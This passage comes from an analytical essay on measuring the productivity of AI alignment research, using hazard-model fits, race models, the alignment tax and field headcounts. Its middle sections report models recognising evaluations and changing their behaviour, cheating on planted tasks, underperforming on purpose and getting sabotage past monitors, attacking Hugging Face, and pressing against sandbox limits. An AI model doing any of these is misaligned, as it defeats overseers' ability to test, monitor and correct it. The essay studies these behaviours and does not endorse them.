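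$$1.386\, e^{-12\sigma} = 0.511 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma = \frac{1}{12}\ln\frac{1.386}{0.511} \approx 0.083$$

Gan's full version adds the danger of waiting. The model that the lab already has carries a starting hazard of 0.00235 a month, which shrinks as knowledge builds up:

$$0.00235\,\frac{1-e^{-12\sigma}}{\sigma} + 1.386\,e^{-12\sigma} = 0.511$$

The solution is $\sigma = 0.0861$, and putting it back into the equation confirms it. Waiting adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, so the shortcut was already close. A month of research at the usual share therefore removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and the danger halves every eight months. (The 2.9 months per halving in Gan's scenario is the speed with all compute in safety research.)

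So the 8.3 percent follows entirely from two example probabilities and one assumed pause. The table below shows how much it depends on the second probability. The 40 percent row is Gan's, and the other rows are new calculations from his equation that keep his 75 percent, 12 months and starting hazard.

| Risk with the cap in place | $\sigma$ per month | Later hazard removed per month | Months to halve the danger |
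|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.117 | 11.0 percent | 5.9 |
| 40 percent (Gan) | 0.086 | 8.3 percent | 8.0 |
| 50 percent | 0.060 | 5.8 percent | 11.5 |
| 60 percent | 0.037 | 3.6 percent | 18.9 |

The yield varies by a factor of more than three. In the last row, one halving at the usual share takes longer than the 18-month takeoff. That yield is 0.43 of Gan's fitted value. In his scenario, if productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, no policy can both cap the monthly risk and keep delays within a year. I doubt that a group that wrote "around 40%" as an illustration would have insisted on 40% over 50%.

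The fit depends only on the ratio of the two cumulative hazards, because Gan scales the starting hazard along with the rest. The level of the first probability therefore matters little by itself. Someone who put the full-speed risk at 25 percent and the capped risk at 10 percent would get almost the same yield. Gan notes that a group of forecasters put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that the median AI researcher in surveys says 5 to 10 percent. Those people can disagree with the AI Futures Project about the danger and still share its implied view of safety research. To tell whether they do, one would also need their estimates of the risk after a year of extra work, which surveys rarely collect.

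Reading the 40 percent as a pause is harder to defend. The AI Futures Project does not expect the cap to work through research time alone. A company trying to stay under it would also withdraw models it caught misbehaving, choose safer but less efficient designs, and pay for heavy monitoring. Gan attributes the whole fall from 75 to 40 percent to 12 months of research, so if these other measures caused part of the fall, the fitted yield is too high.

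A pause also frees the half of the lab's compute that had gone to capability research. In the fit, none of it goes to safety research. If all of it did, then by Gan's own formula for extra compute researchers would learn 2.16 times as fast during the pause, and a yield of only 0.040 at the usual share would produce the same 40 percent. Halving the length of the pause, on the other hand, roughly doubles the fitted yield. (Both figures are again arithmetic on his equation.)

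Nobody has compared Jones's number with Gan's, and they are very far apart. In Jones's baseline, halving the removable risk costs a year of American GDP. In Gan's scenario, halving the danger takes eight months of one-twentieth of a lab's compute. Even if that lab's compute cost as much as all American investment in AI, which Lashkari put at about 1 percent of GDP, Gan's halving would cost about 0.03 percent of GDP, some 3,000 times less than Jones's. Putting that productivity into Jones's equation lowers optimal spending from 15.8 percent of GDP to about 0.05 percent. Jones's uniform draw of $\xi$ comes nowhere near that productivity, because even a $\xi$ of 0.99 means fewer than seven halvings for a year's GDP.

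The comparison is rough because Jones's risk includes people using AI to do harm, while Gan counts only loss of control, and because Gan's lab learns some of what it knows without using compute. Both could be right if the returns to safety spending fall steeply somewhere between a lab's budget and a nation's. Jones's equation cannot represent such a fall, because in it the first and last dollars of a year's GDP are equally effective at cutting the remaining risk.

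### What extra effort adds

The shape of that response is the main subject of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, who study how the price of compute affects a race between developers. Each developer buys compute and splits it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Safety $s$ is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so an $s$ of 9 means nine chances in ten. The two equations are

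$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta} \qquad\qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

where $X_s$ and $X_p$ are the compute spent on safety and performance, and $p$ is performance. (The letters belong to this model. Its $\alpha$ has nothing to do with Jones's, and its $\beta$ is not the one that measures how fast ideas get harder to find.) $A$ sets the level. The exponent $\alpha$ is the compute elasticity of safety, the percentage by which the odds improve when safety compute rises by 1 percent. $\theta$ is the penalty that performance imposes, since more capable systems may be harder to make safe.

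If a developer doubles all its compute without changing the split, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. Jensen and colleagues illustrate the model with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. Start from odds of 9 to 1. With a mild penalty of $\theta = 0.5$, doubling the compute raises the odds to 10.7 to 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster goes from 90 to 91.5 percent. With a severe one, $\theta = 2$, the odds fall to 6.4 to 1 and the chance drops to 86.4 percent. The tipping point is $\theta = \alpha/\beta$. Above it, dearer compute makes the race safer, because developers cut performance and the gain from that outweighs the safety work they give up. Below it, dearer compute makes the race more dangerous. (They could not solve the model on paper, so they tested this and their other claims numerically at many chosen parameter values.)

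A government deciding whether to subsidise or tax chips needs two safety exponents even to know the direction of the policy's effect, and neither has been estimated. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does. They point to two papers, from 2021 and 2022, that found power laws on some safety benchmarks when training language models as assistants. In the later one, models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved in similar ways as they grew. These results give some reason to model safety as a power law, but they don't give a value for $\alpha$, because a score on a harmlessness benchmark is very different from the odds of avoiding a disaster.

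The level of $A$ matters here too, because a developer who thinks it is high thinks safety is easy and spends less on it. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two rivals' beliefs about $A$ are far enough apart, a subsidy does more good when it goes to the one who thinks safety is hard. If their beliefs are closer, the same subsidy can do harm, so disagreement about safety productivity is itself a source of danger in this model.

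Gan's version of the response is more pessimistic about compute. If $s$ now stands for the share of the lab's compute that goes to safety research, researchers add to safety knowledge at the usual monthly yield times a learning multiplier:

$$y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

When a lab devotes the usual 5 percent of its compute to safety research, the multiplier on its speed of learning is 1. Half of that comes from learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what the lab finds out by studying models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only 21 percent, and devoting all of the lab's compute to safety research, a twentyfold increase, raises the multiplier to 2.74.

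Both halves of the formula are assumptions, which Gan lists as illustrative parameters, and they strongly affect any argument about safety budgets. For example, the AI Futures Project proposes a floor of 25 percent for safety research. Under Gan's formula, this fivefold increase makes learning 1.6 times as fast, and the danger halves every five months instead of every eight. Without the free learning, but with the square root, learning is 2.2 times as fast. If the square root is also removed, five times the compute produces five times the knowledge, and the danger halves every seven weeks. For software, the wide estimates of $\lambda$ for chess and computer vision provide some evidence on duplicated work and coordination. Gan does not use this evidence, and it isn't obvious that he should.

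### Nothing gets harder to find

Unlike the software equation, these models have no counterpart to the original $\beta$, which slows progress as ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation, each year's GDP removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, whether it is the first or the fifth. In Gan's baseline, the thousandth insight is as easy to find as the first, because the stock $S$ does not affect its own growth. Jensen and colleagues note that their performance equation matches the standard one with this effect removed, and they assume that safety follows a similar law.

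The size of this assumption in Gan's model depends on what counts as effort. On his full-speed path, the safety share stays at 5 percent while the lab's compute doubles every six months, so safety compute also doubles every six months. The danger from a model of a given capability halves about every eight months. If effort means safety compute, the rule for steady growth gives an $r$ of $6/8$, or about 0.75, somewhat below the estimates for software. If effort means the safety share, effort stays constant while the danger keeps halving at the same pace indefinitely, so $\beta = 0$ and $r$ has no finite value.

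Both descriptions fit the same 18 months equally well, but their predictions differ when compute stops growing and research continues. Gan fits his yield to such a pause, using the second description. Under the first, learning would slow during the pause because no extra chips would arrive to offset the harder problems.

Suppose safety research starts at Gan's pace and continues with flat effort for 30 months, which is the takeoff period plus a year of delay. If progress doesn't get harder, the danger falls by a factor of 13. If $\beta$ is 1, so that the same team works half as fast once it has halved the danger, the danger falls by a factor of only 3.6.

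There is a case for leaving out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Alignment is a young field, and earlier work may help later work more than it uses up a fixed supply of ideas. The AI Futures Project expects smarter AI systems to become useful alignment researchers, which would make each month of research more productive. Gan tests that idea by letting the yield triple over the takeoff period. But better tools could raise the yield even as ideas get harder to find, so a modeller could reasonably include both effects.

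### Knowledge that wears off

Gan does build in a way for knowledge to lose value, though he sets it to zero in his baseline. With $F$ for capability, which runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and $\dot F$ for its rate of increase, the stock changes by

$$\dot S = \sigma\, y(s) - d\,\dot F\, S$$

The last term removes knowledge in proportion to how much capability increases. It has no effect while capability is constant, so a pause doesn't make old findings obsolete. If $d$ is $\ln 2$, half of what researchers knew at the start of the takeoff still applies at the end.

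Danger falls exponentially with $S$, so losing half of the safety knowledge removes much more than half of the reduction. Knowledge worth 4 units cuts the danger about 55-fold, but the remaining 2 units cut it only about sevenfold. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed research compute going to safety, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent if all knowledge carries over, but only to about 31 percent if half is lost.

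The loss also affects when to pause. With full transfer, the best moment is the start of the takeoff, even if the yield triples along the way. With half the knowledge lost and a constant yield, the best moment is month two, though waiting gains almost nothing. With both the loss and the rising yield, it is month nine. Advice to a government on when to pause therefore depends on how quickly alignment findings go stale and how much AI improves alignment research, and Gan picked illustrative values for both.

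The performance penalty $\theta$ plays a similar role in Jensen and colleagues' model. When $\theta$ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding disaster for the same safety effort. The penalty can also be negative, for products such as self-driving cars that nobody would buy unless they were safe. But developers in this model choose only once, so the penalty combines two effects that a race model over time has to separate. A stronger AI model may be more dangerous, which raises the hazard before any protection in Gan's equations, or the old protection may no longer work on it, which is $d$. An engineer would respond to the first by doing more of the same research and to the second by redoing some of it.

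Jones has a single period and a single risk, so his equation has no place for a loss of this kind.

### Reused numbers

Much of the other formal work on this trade-off doesn't need a measured productivity for safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) says the work closest to his own is a static race model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. He also cites a race model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which the safety threshold is set outside the model. Such models can show that competition leads to too little safety work, or which policies help, without an estimate of how many months of research it takes to halve a danger.

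The models that do give months and percentages tend to share their inputs. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether the compute that safety needs should come from customers or capability research, using the safety technology that Gan fitted to the 75 and 40 percent. In its main example, taking compute from customers early in the takeoff lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The cumulative hazard falls by a little under half in both cases because the underlying yield is the same. Gan builds on the same model in two other papers, one on competing labs and one on agreements between countries to pause.

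All of these are recent preprints by Gan alone, who directed Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code. Redoing the algebra behind the yield gives the same result. But a reader who sees 8.3 percent in one paper and a probability calculated from it in the next could easily mistake them for separate pieces of evidence. Both come from an example in a blog post that took its writers "the better part of a week" to put together.

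## Why the software efficiency measure does not transfer to alignment

Replacing these judgments with a measurement would require applying the software procedure to alignment. Someone would have to fix a level of safety, record the resources needed to reach it each year, and compare the trend with the growth of research effort. Some of the obstacles are gaps in the data that AI companies could fill, but others would remain even if every company published everything it had.

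### A target that moves

Matching GPT-2's accuracy with less compute is clearly a gain. But a safety target limits what a model does, so a model too weak to cause harm meets it automatically. GPT-2 can't break into a server, so it would get a perfect score on a test of whether AI agents stay out of servers they have no permission to enter. The minimum compute needed to pass that test was close to zero in 2019 and still is.

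A useful target therefore has to combine ability with restraint, and what counts as restraint changes as models gain skills. Developers publish a system card, a report on safety tests, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, because recent models had become too good at them. It also tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, up from six, and warns against directly comparing its scores with those in earlier cards.

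This is mostly a problem of missing data. Statisticians who track consumer prices have the same problem when shops replace one product with another, and they handle it by pricing both products in an overlapping year and linking the two series. Safety testers could similarly run the old and new tests on one model. If failures fall from 8 to 4 percent on the old test between models A and B, and from 20 to 10 percent on the new test between B and C, the linked series has two halvings. OpenAI already has some of the data needed, since it reran Astra after updating some of its alignment tests in September 2026. However, linking assumes that a halving on one test is worth as much as a halving on another.

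LaCroix (2026) raises an objection that linking can't answer. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* denies that alignment is a single technical property and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Misalignment can arise because developers specified the wrong objective, because people cannot see what the system is doing, or because the people it affects want different things. Progress on one of these doesn't guarantee progress on the others, so combining them into a single number requires weights, and choosing the weights is a political decision. This is an obstacle in principle to a general measure of alignment, but it matters less for race models, which need the probability of one outcome that nearly everyone wants to avoid.

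### A failure nobody has seen

That outcome hasn't happened. The closest events so far have been recoverable, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

A run of months without a catastrophe gives little information about the hazard. With a constant hazard $h$, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in $T$ months is $e^{-hT}$, so two years without one rule out only a hazard above 12.5 percent a month (at the usual 95 percent level). Gan's starting hazard is 0.00235 a month, or one expected catastrophe in 35 years. An observer would need centuries to notice that researchers had halved it. Because Gan's catastrophe is irreversible, the data would also end when the first one occurred.

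No lab could fix this by publishing more. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out that nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might be civilisation-wide. The possible inputs to a general-purpose system are also effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests covers them. Researchers instead use the smaller failures that models show in tests as a proxy.

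### Models that recognise a test

The proxy works only if a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and the independent evaluator Apollo Research reported that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent over a single training run.

Several newer figures are higher. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, against 72 percent for its predecessor. The model disclosed its awareness in 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels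 within a few months. These figures come from different tests and count different things, so they don't show a trend. In the environments used for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), models very rarely mentioned being tested, although the researchers think some were probably aware and didn't write it down.

A model's written answers are a poor guide to what it can distinguish. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models with public weights. At its best layer in each model, the classifier separated test prompts from ordinary chat with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It may partly be detecting style, since benchmark questions are also written differently from chat. Another AI model judged the written answers and found no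 sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of them. Across prompts, the correlation between the classifier's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19.

Awareness does not always change behaviour, and when it does, the direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The writer calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

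A larger comparison found something like the opposite. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models did on a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and 5 to 24 percent of real ones. Their success in the test depended on what they guessed it was for. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts when they identified its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 percent when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

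Awareness can therefore create or hide progress in a series of test results. Let $a$ be the share of test cases in which the model recognises the test, $f$ its failure rate when it doesn't, and $g$ its failure rate when it does. Testers observe

$$(1-a)f + a\,g$$

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, so $g = 0$. If $a$ rises from 72 to 80 percent, as in the Claude figures, and nothing else changes, the observed failure rate falls by 29 percent, or about half a halving. At Gan's pace of eight months per halving, that would look like four months of successful safety research, even though none took place. If $g$ is higher than $f$, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest for one test, the same rise in awareness makes safety look worse, so a modeller can't correct for the bias without knowing its sign.

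OpenAI has tried to remove the effect of test awareness by replaying old internal coding tasks with a new model. On these, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of cases, against 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra's lead over Sol on serious misbehaviour was about as large as before. This is decent evidence that the lead is real, but the filter removes only the awareness that models put into words. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, said that because of the higher awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" in either direction.

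Part of this obstacle is missing data, and more realistic tests would help. But models get better at spotting artificial settings as their general capability grows. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that the next generation of models may recognise a test as artificial even if the previous generation took it for real. Test designers therefore have to keep making their tests more realistic, and the unit they measure in may change with every model.

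### Protection that wears off

OpenAI has published an example of the loss that Gan's term $d$ stands for. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, to catch bad behaviour. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that this works less well than it did on Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding coded messages in its reasoning.

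Some safety gains last. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) from earlier testing periods, and Astra resists them.

The only obstacle here is missing data. A lab could freeze a protective method, apply it unchanged to each new generation of models and record how much protection is left. Protection, measured in halvings of the danger, can fall faster than the share of attempts caught. If a monitor misses 10 percent of sabotage attempts on one model, it provides 3.3 halvings. If it misses 55 percent on the next, it provides 0.9. The share it catches has fallen by half, from 90 to 45 percent, but it has lost almost three-quarters of its protection.

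### Weak links and sudden insights

The production function describes smooth progress, in which each bit of effort adds a little, but protection may not accumulate that way. Suppose there are four routes to a catastrophe, each contributing a quarter of the hazard, and researchers make three of them a hundred times safer, or 6.6 halvings each. The total hazard falls only to 25.75 percent of its original level, less than two halvings, because the fourth route is untouched. Counting progress by topic would therefore overstate the reduction in total hazard.

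Safeguards arranged one behind another have the opposite effect. If a dangerous action has to get past three independent checks and each catches 90 percent, one in a thousand gets through. Halving the miss rate of each check reduces that to one in eight thousand. Real systems have some of both arrangements, in unknown proportions, and researchers can't collect data on routes that nobody has thought of.

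Progress might also come from a single insight. Safety research would then achieve little until someone had the idea, and almost everything once they did. Jumps alone don't rule out the software method, since the estimate for chess held up despite Stockfish's jump in 2020. If alignment depends on one or two ideas, a modeller could replace the production function with a monthly chance of discovery. At 5 percent a month, researchers would have a 59 percent chance of finding the idea by the end of an 18-month takeoff, and a year's pause would raise that to 78 percent. But we have no data to tell whether the rate should be 5 percent or 0.5 percent, because the discovery hasn't happened.

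### Research that counts twice

Estimating $r$ also requires separating alignment effort from other work, but the same work often improves both alignment and capability. OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of its pretraining data to the grading of its reinforcement learning. Such changes are also the main ways to improve capability, so it isn't obvious how many of the people who made them should count as alignment researchers.

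Capability research can also undo safety. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* discusses an internal OpenAI model trained to work on its own for very long periods without giving up. When it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, it applied the same persistence there. So the hazard of a new model is the danger its capability brings multiplied by the fraction of that danger that remains after researchers add protections. If capability research doubles the danger while alignment researchers halve the fraction that remains, the hazard stays the same, and a naive estimate puts the returns to alignment research at zero.

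Outside research usually makes a field's own researchers look more productive than they are, but in alignment it can also make them look less productive. A lab could separate the effect of its safety methods from that of outside research by training two otherwise identical models, one with those methods and one without, and comparing their behavior. The lab would have to pay for the second model and keep it contained, but these are practical obstacles of cost and data.

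### The alignment tax

The closest thing alignment has to software efficiency is the alignment tax, the extra cost of building a system that meets a fixed safety bar, compared with building an equally capable one that doesn't. If $C_0$ is the cost without the bar and $C_1$ the cost with it, the tax is

$$\tau = \frac{C_1}{C_0} - 1$$

A model that costs \$100 million to build, or \$140 million with the safety work, has a tax of 40 percent.

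This avoids the GPT-2 problem, because both systems have the same ability. It also uses a unit that companies already use, and it matters for competition because a developer in a race is more likely to accept a penalty of 4 percent than one of 40 percent. It would quantify the burden of two measures in the AI Futures Project's proposal that Gan's fit leaves out, heavy monitoring and safer but less efficient designs. Data are scarce, though. OpenAI uses tools to monitor all of Astra's external work for misaligned behaviour and says that this has a "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

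Converting the tax into an $r$ is also difficult because the result depends on how efficiency is measured. Suppose the tax on a \$100 million model falls from 40 to 20 to 10 percent while cumulative safety effort doubles twice. The tax has halved twice, which gives an $r$ of 1. But the total cost of a safe system has fallen from \$140 million to \$110 million, about a third of a doubling in efficiency, which gives an $r$ of 0.17. Both measures are legitimate. The tax can also fall without any safety research. A monitor that costs \$10 million adds 10 percent to the cost of a \$100 million model and 3.3 percent to the cost of a \$300 million one.

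When the alignment tax is negative or infinite, progress can't be measured by how often it halves. The tax was arguably negative for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models more useful as well as better behaved. It is infinite if nobody knows how to make a system safe.

The most serious gap is that a test has to determine whether the safe system meets the safety bar. If AI models get better at recognising tests, they can pass with less safety work, and the tax falls whether or not the systems have become safer. The tax measures the resources needed for protections that people know how to implement and verify. A race model needs that measure to represent companies' decisions, but it also needs an estimate of the danger that remains after companies adopt those protections.

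### What medicine can count

Preventing harm doesn't by itself make research unmeasurable. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated research productivity in several fields, and for medicine they used years of life saved. The working-paper version, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the method step by step. Let $\delta_1$ be the death rate from one disease, $\delta_2$ the death rate from everything else, and $LE$ a person's remaining life expectancy. A small fall in $\delta_1$ saves, on average,

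$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_1+\delta_2} \times LE \times \left(-\frac{d\delta_1}{\delta_1}\right)$$

years. The factors are the share of deaths that the disease causes, the years that each victim loses, and the proportional fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths, costs each victim 20 years and becomes 10 percent less deadly, the average person gains half a year.

They measured effort by counting the publications on each disease in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and then by counting only the clinical trials. Research productivity is years saved divided by effort. The figures cover 1975 to 2006 for cancer and 1968 to 2011 for heart disease.

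| Disease | Effort (all publications) | Fall in productivity | Effort (trials only) | Fall in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | up 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | up 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | up 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | up 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | up 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | up 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

Even here the answer depends on the effort series. For all cancers, productivity either hardly fell or fell by almost five times.

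The algebra would carry over to alignment almost unchanged. A death rate is a hazard, the same kind of quantity that race models use, and the last factor in the formula is the increase in Gan's stock of safety knowledge $S$ when capability is held fixed. But alignment lacks the observed $\delta_1$ that medicine has. Many people die of cancer every year, doctors record the cause, and the disease was recognisably the same in 2006 as in 1975.

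Medicine has a version of the testing problem too. Bloom and colleagues measured cancer deaths through five-year survival after diagnosis, which improves when doctors find tumours earlier, even if nobody lives longer. But epidemiologists who suspect this can check deaths in the whole population, and for heart disease Bloom and colleagues used the plain death rate among people aged 55 to 64. Alignment researchers have no comparable record to check when they suspect that a model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

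### Learning from the failures that do happen

Some developers would say this is too gloomy, because today's models fail often enough for the failures to be counted, and the counts are falling. For example, OpenAI's existing tests had missed the persistent model's behaviour, but the company had limited and monitored the model's use, so it saw the problem, paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. Astra later received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol on the same 54,000 coding tasks, and one halving per generation is the kind of estimate a race model needs as an input.

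Whether it is the right number depends on whether small failures and catastrophic ones have the same causes. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to models being too eager to finish a task and reading their permissions too broadly, and it considers the Hugging Face attack a severe case of this. If a takeover would also result from overeagerness, then progress on the small failures would help prevent one, in the same way that airlines prevent crashes by learning from near misses.

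The argument fails for a danger that only a model concealing its misalignment poses. OpenAI's monitor grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and level 4 means that an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. Level 4 has only ever triggered by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor. The level 3 series has data, but the level 4 series, which is closer to what race models are about, is all zeros. Halvings at level 3 are little evidence about level 4 unless someone shows that the two levels have moved together, which no one can do until level 4 has moved.

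### Whether there is a function at all

A more radical view is that alignment has no production function, so there is nothing to estimate. One exceptional researcher might matter more than a thousand average ones, and the right team might solve what ten times as many scattered people could not. In that case, doubling effort has no definite effect. The field also lacks base rates, well-defined kinds of failure and stable dynamics, which is why, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a numerical safety threshold makes no sense for it. LaCroix goes further and expects institutions to manage misalignment indefinitely, with no technical solution to work towards.

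The argument about talent would also rule out usable trends in chess programming and chip design, which have exceptional people and lucky teams too, yet their totals follow such trends. The point about stability is stronger, because a function whose parameters change with every generation of models is of little use for predicting the next one. But anyone who sets a safety budget or proposes a pause already assumes that extra research provides some amount of protection. A modeller can at least write separate functions for the dangers that produce countable failures, such as prompt injection, and enter the rest as an explicit guess.

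## Counting the effort: people, money, compute and AI labour

The effort that goes into alignment research is poorly measured, although staff, salaries and computing budgets should be easier to count than the value of results. The field has only one census, which relies on guesses about the size of each team, and no company publishes how much compute it gives to safety. AI systems now also do part of the research, so a count of people captures less of the effort every year.

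### The census

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, with the year each began and an estimate of its full-time staff. In September 2025, 67 were still active and employed 604 people. An earlier version of the post gave 620 because of a duplicate entry. A second list has about 500 people working on policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese fitted exponential curves to the years 2010 to 2025 and found that technical staff grew 21 percent a year and technical organisations 24 percent.

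He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". For the large companies, he used research agendas and papers, and counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

McAleese made a similar count in 2022 and found about 300 technical researchers. His model at the time predicted 484 for 2025. The new count is 25 percent above that forecast, but he also changed his method, so the gap doesn't show that the field grew faster than predicted. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he assumed that each had always been its present size, which puts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. One reader who was around in 2015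 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, while the new series has about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high.

There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition. Two pages of an online wiki, *Field Building Analysis* and *Safety Research & Resources*, still give his figures of 600 and 500 as the size of the field.

### Who belongs in it

Most objections in the replies are about people the list leaves out. McAleese mainly counted organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, and much relevant academic work doesn't carry that label. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said his group had about 18 technical staff, compared with 10 on the list. The technical list includes only one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 people. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members.

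Other errors make the count too high. The policy list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them study questions relevant to advanced AI.

The most interesting reply came from a reader who noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since the 2022 version, as if he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, the present count is too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese answered that a change in his backfilling rule accounts for part of the rise, which is true, but he also said he had added organisations, which supports the reader's point.

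A separate count of the largest labs supports the suspicion. The columnist Parmy Olson asked the labs for staff numbers, and when they declined she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm that searches LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her March 2026 column, reports 373 people in safety roles at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Of the 373, 119 are at Anthropic. McAleese counts 85 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined and doesn't list xAI.

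The two counts differ partly because they cover different people. Glass.ai included security staff, fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, and it counted half a year later. It may also have overcounted at xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimate was too low, and Anthropic objected that safety work there is spread across all its key teams. None of them offered a better number. Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's figure raises his total from 604 to 892.

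The widest definition includes everyone at the labs and universities who works on major risks from AI. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the number at "several thousand people".

For a race model, the growth rate of the headcount matters more than its level, and that rate depends on when the people missing from McAleese's list joined the field. The table shows five versions of the series, all newly calculated from his list. The last two assume that he missed as many people as he found.

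| Version of the series | 2020 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team always had its present size | 154 | 604 | 31 percent |
| Each team grew steadily from one person | 80 | 604 | 50 percent |
| No interpretability, evaluation, security or forecasting groups | 154 | 356 | 18 percent |
| Twice the people, with all the extra ones joining after 2020 | 154 | 1,208 | 51 percent |
| Twice the people, with all the extra ones there since 2020 | 758 | 1,208 | 10 percent |

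The first row shows faster growth than McAleese's own 21 percent because his curve includes the slow decade before 2020. The second row uses the same organisations and the same 2025 total as the first, so the whole difference comes from the rule for filling in past years. As a rough check on that rule, the first row's method implies 386 people in 2022 and the second's implies about 158. The first is closer to McAleese's count at the time, which was about 300 and probably missed some people.

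The third row is nearer to alignment research in the strict sense, and it grows much more slowly. Every group in the four excluded categories began in 2021 or later, so excluding them removes nothing from 2020 and 248 people from 2025. (This is a crude cut. McAleese files all of Anthropic's 40 under interpretability, so they all disappear.)

The last two rows have the same level in 2025, but one grows five times as fast as the other. The field has grown slowly if the missing people are academics who have studied robustness or verification for years, and about as fast as the highest estimates if they are recent hires at the labs. Asking the groups already on the list how many people they had in 2020 would improve the series more than looking for more groups.

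### Against capabilities research

A reader replying to McAleese compared his 21 percent annual growth figure with capabilities research, which they thought was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. The evidence was mixed. Machine-learning papers double about every two years, or 41 percent a year, while OpenAI grew from about 300 to about 3,000 employees in four years, or 78 percent a year.

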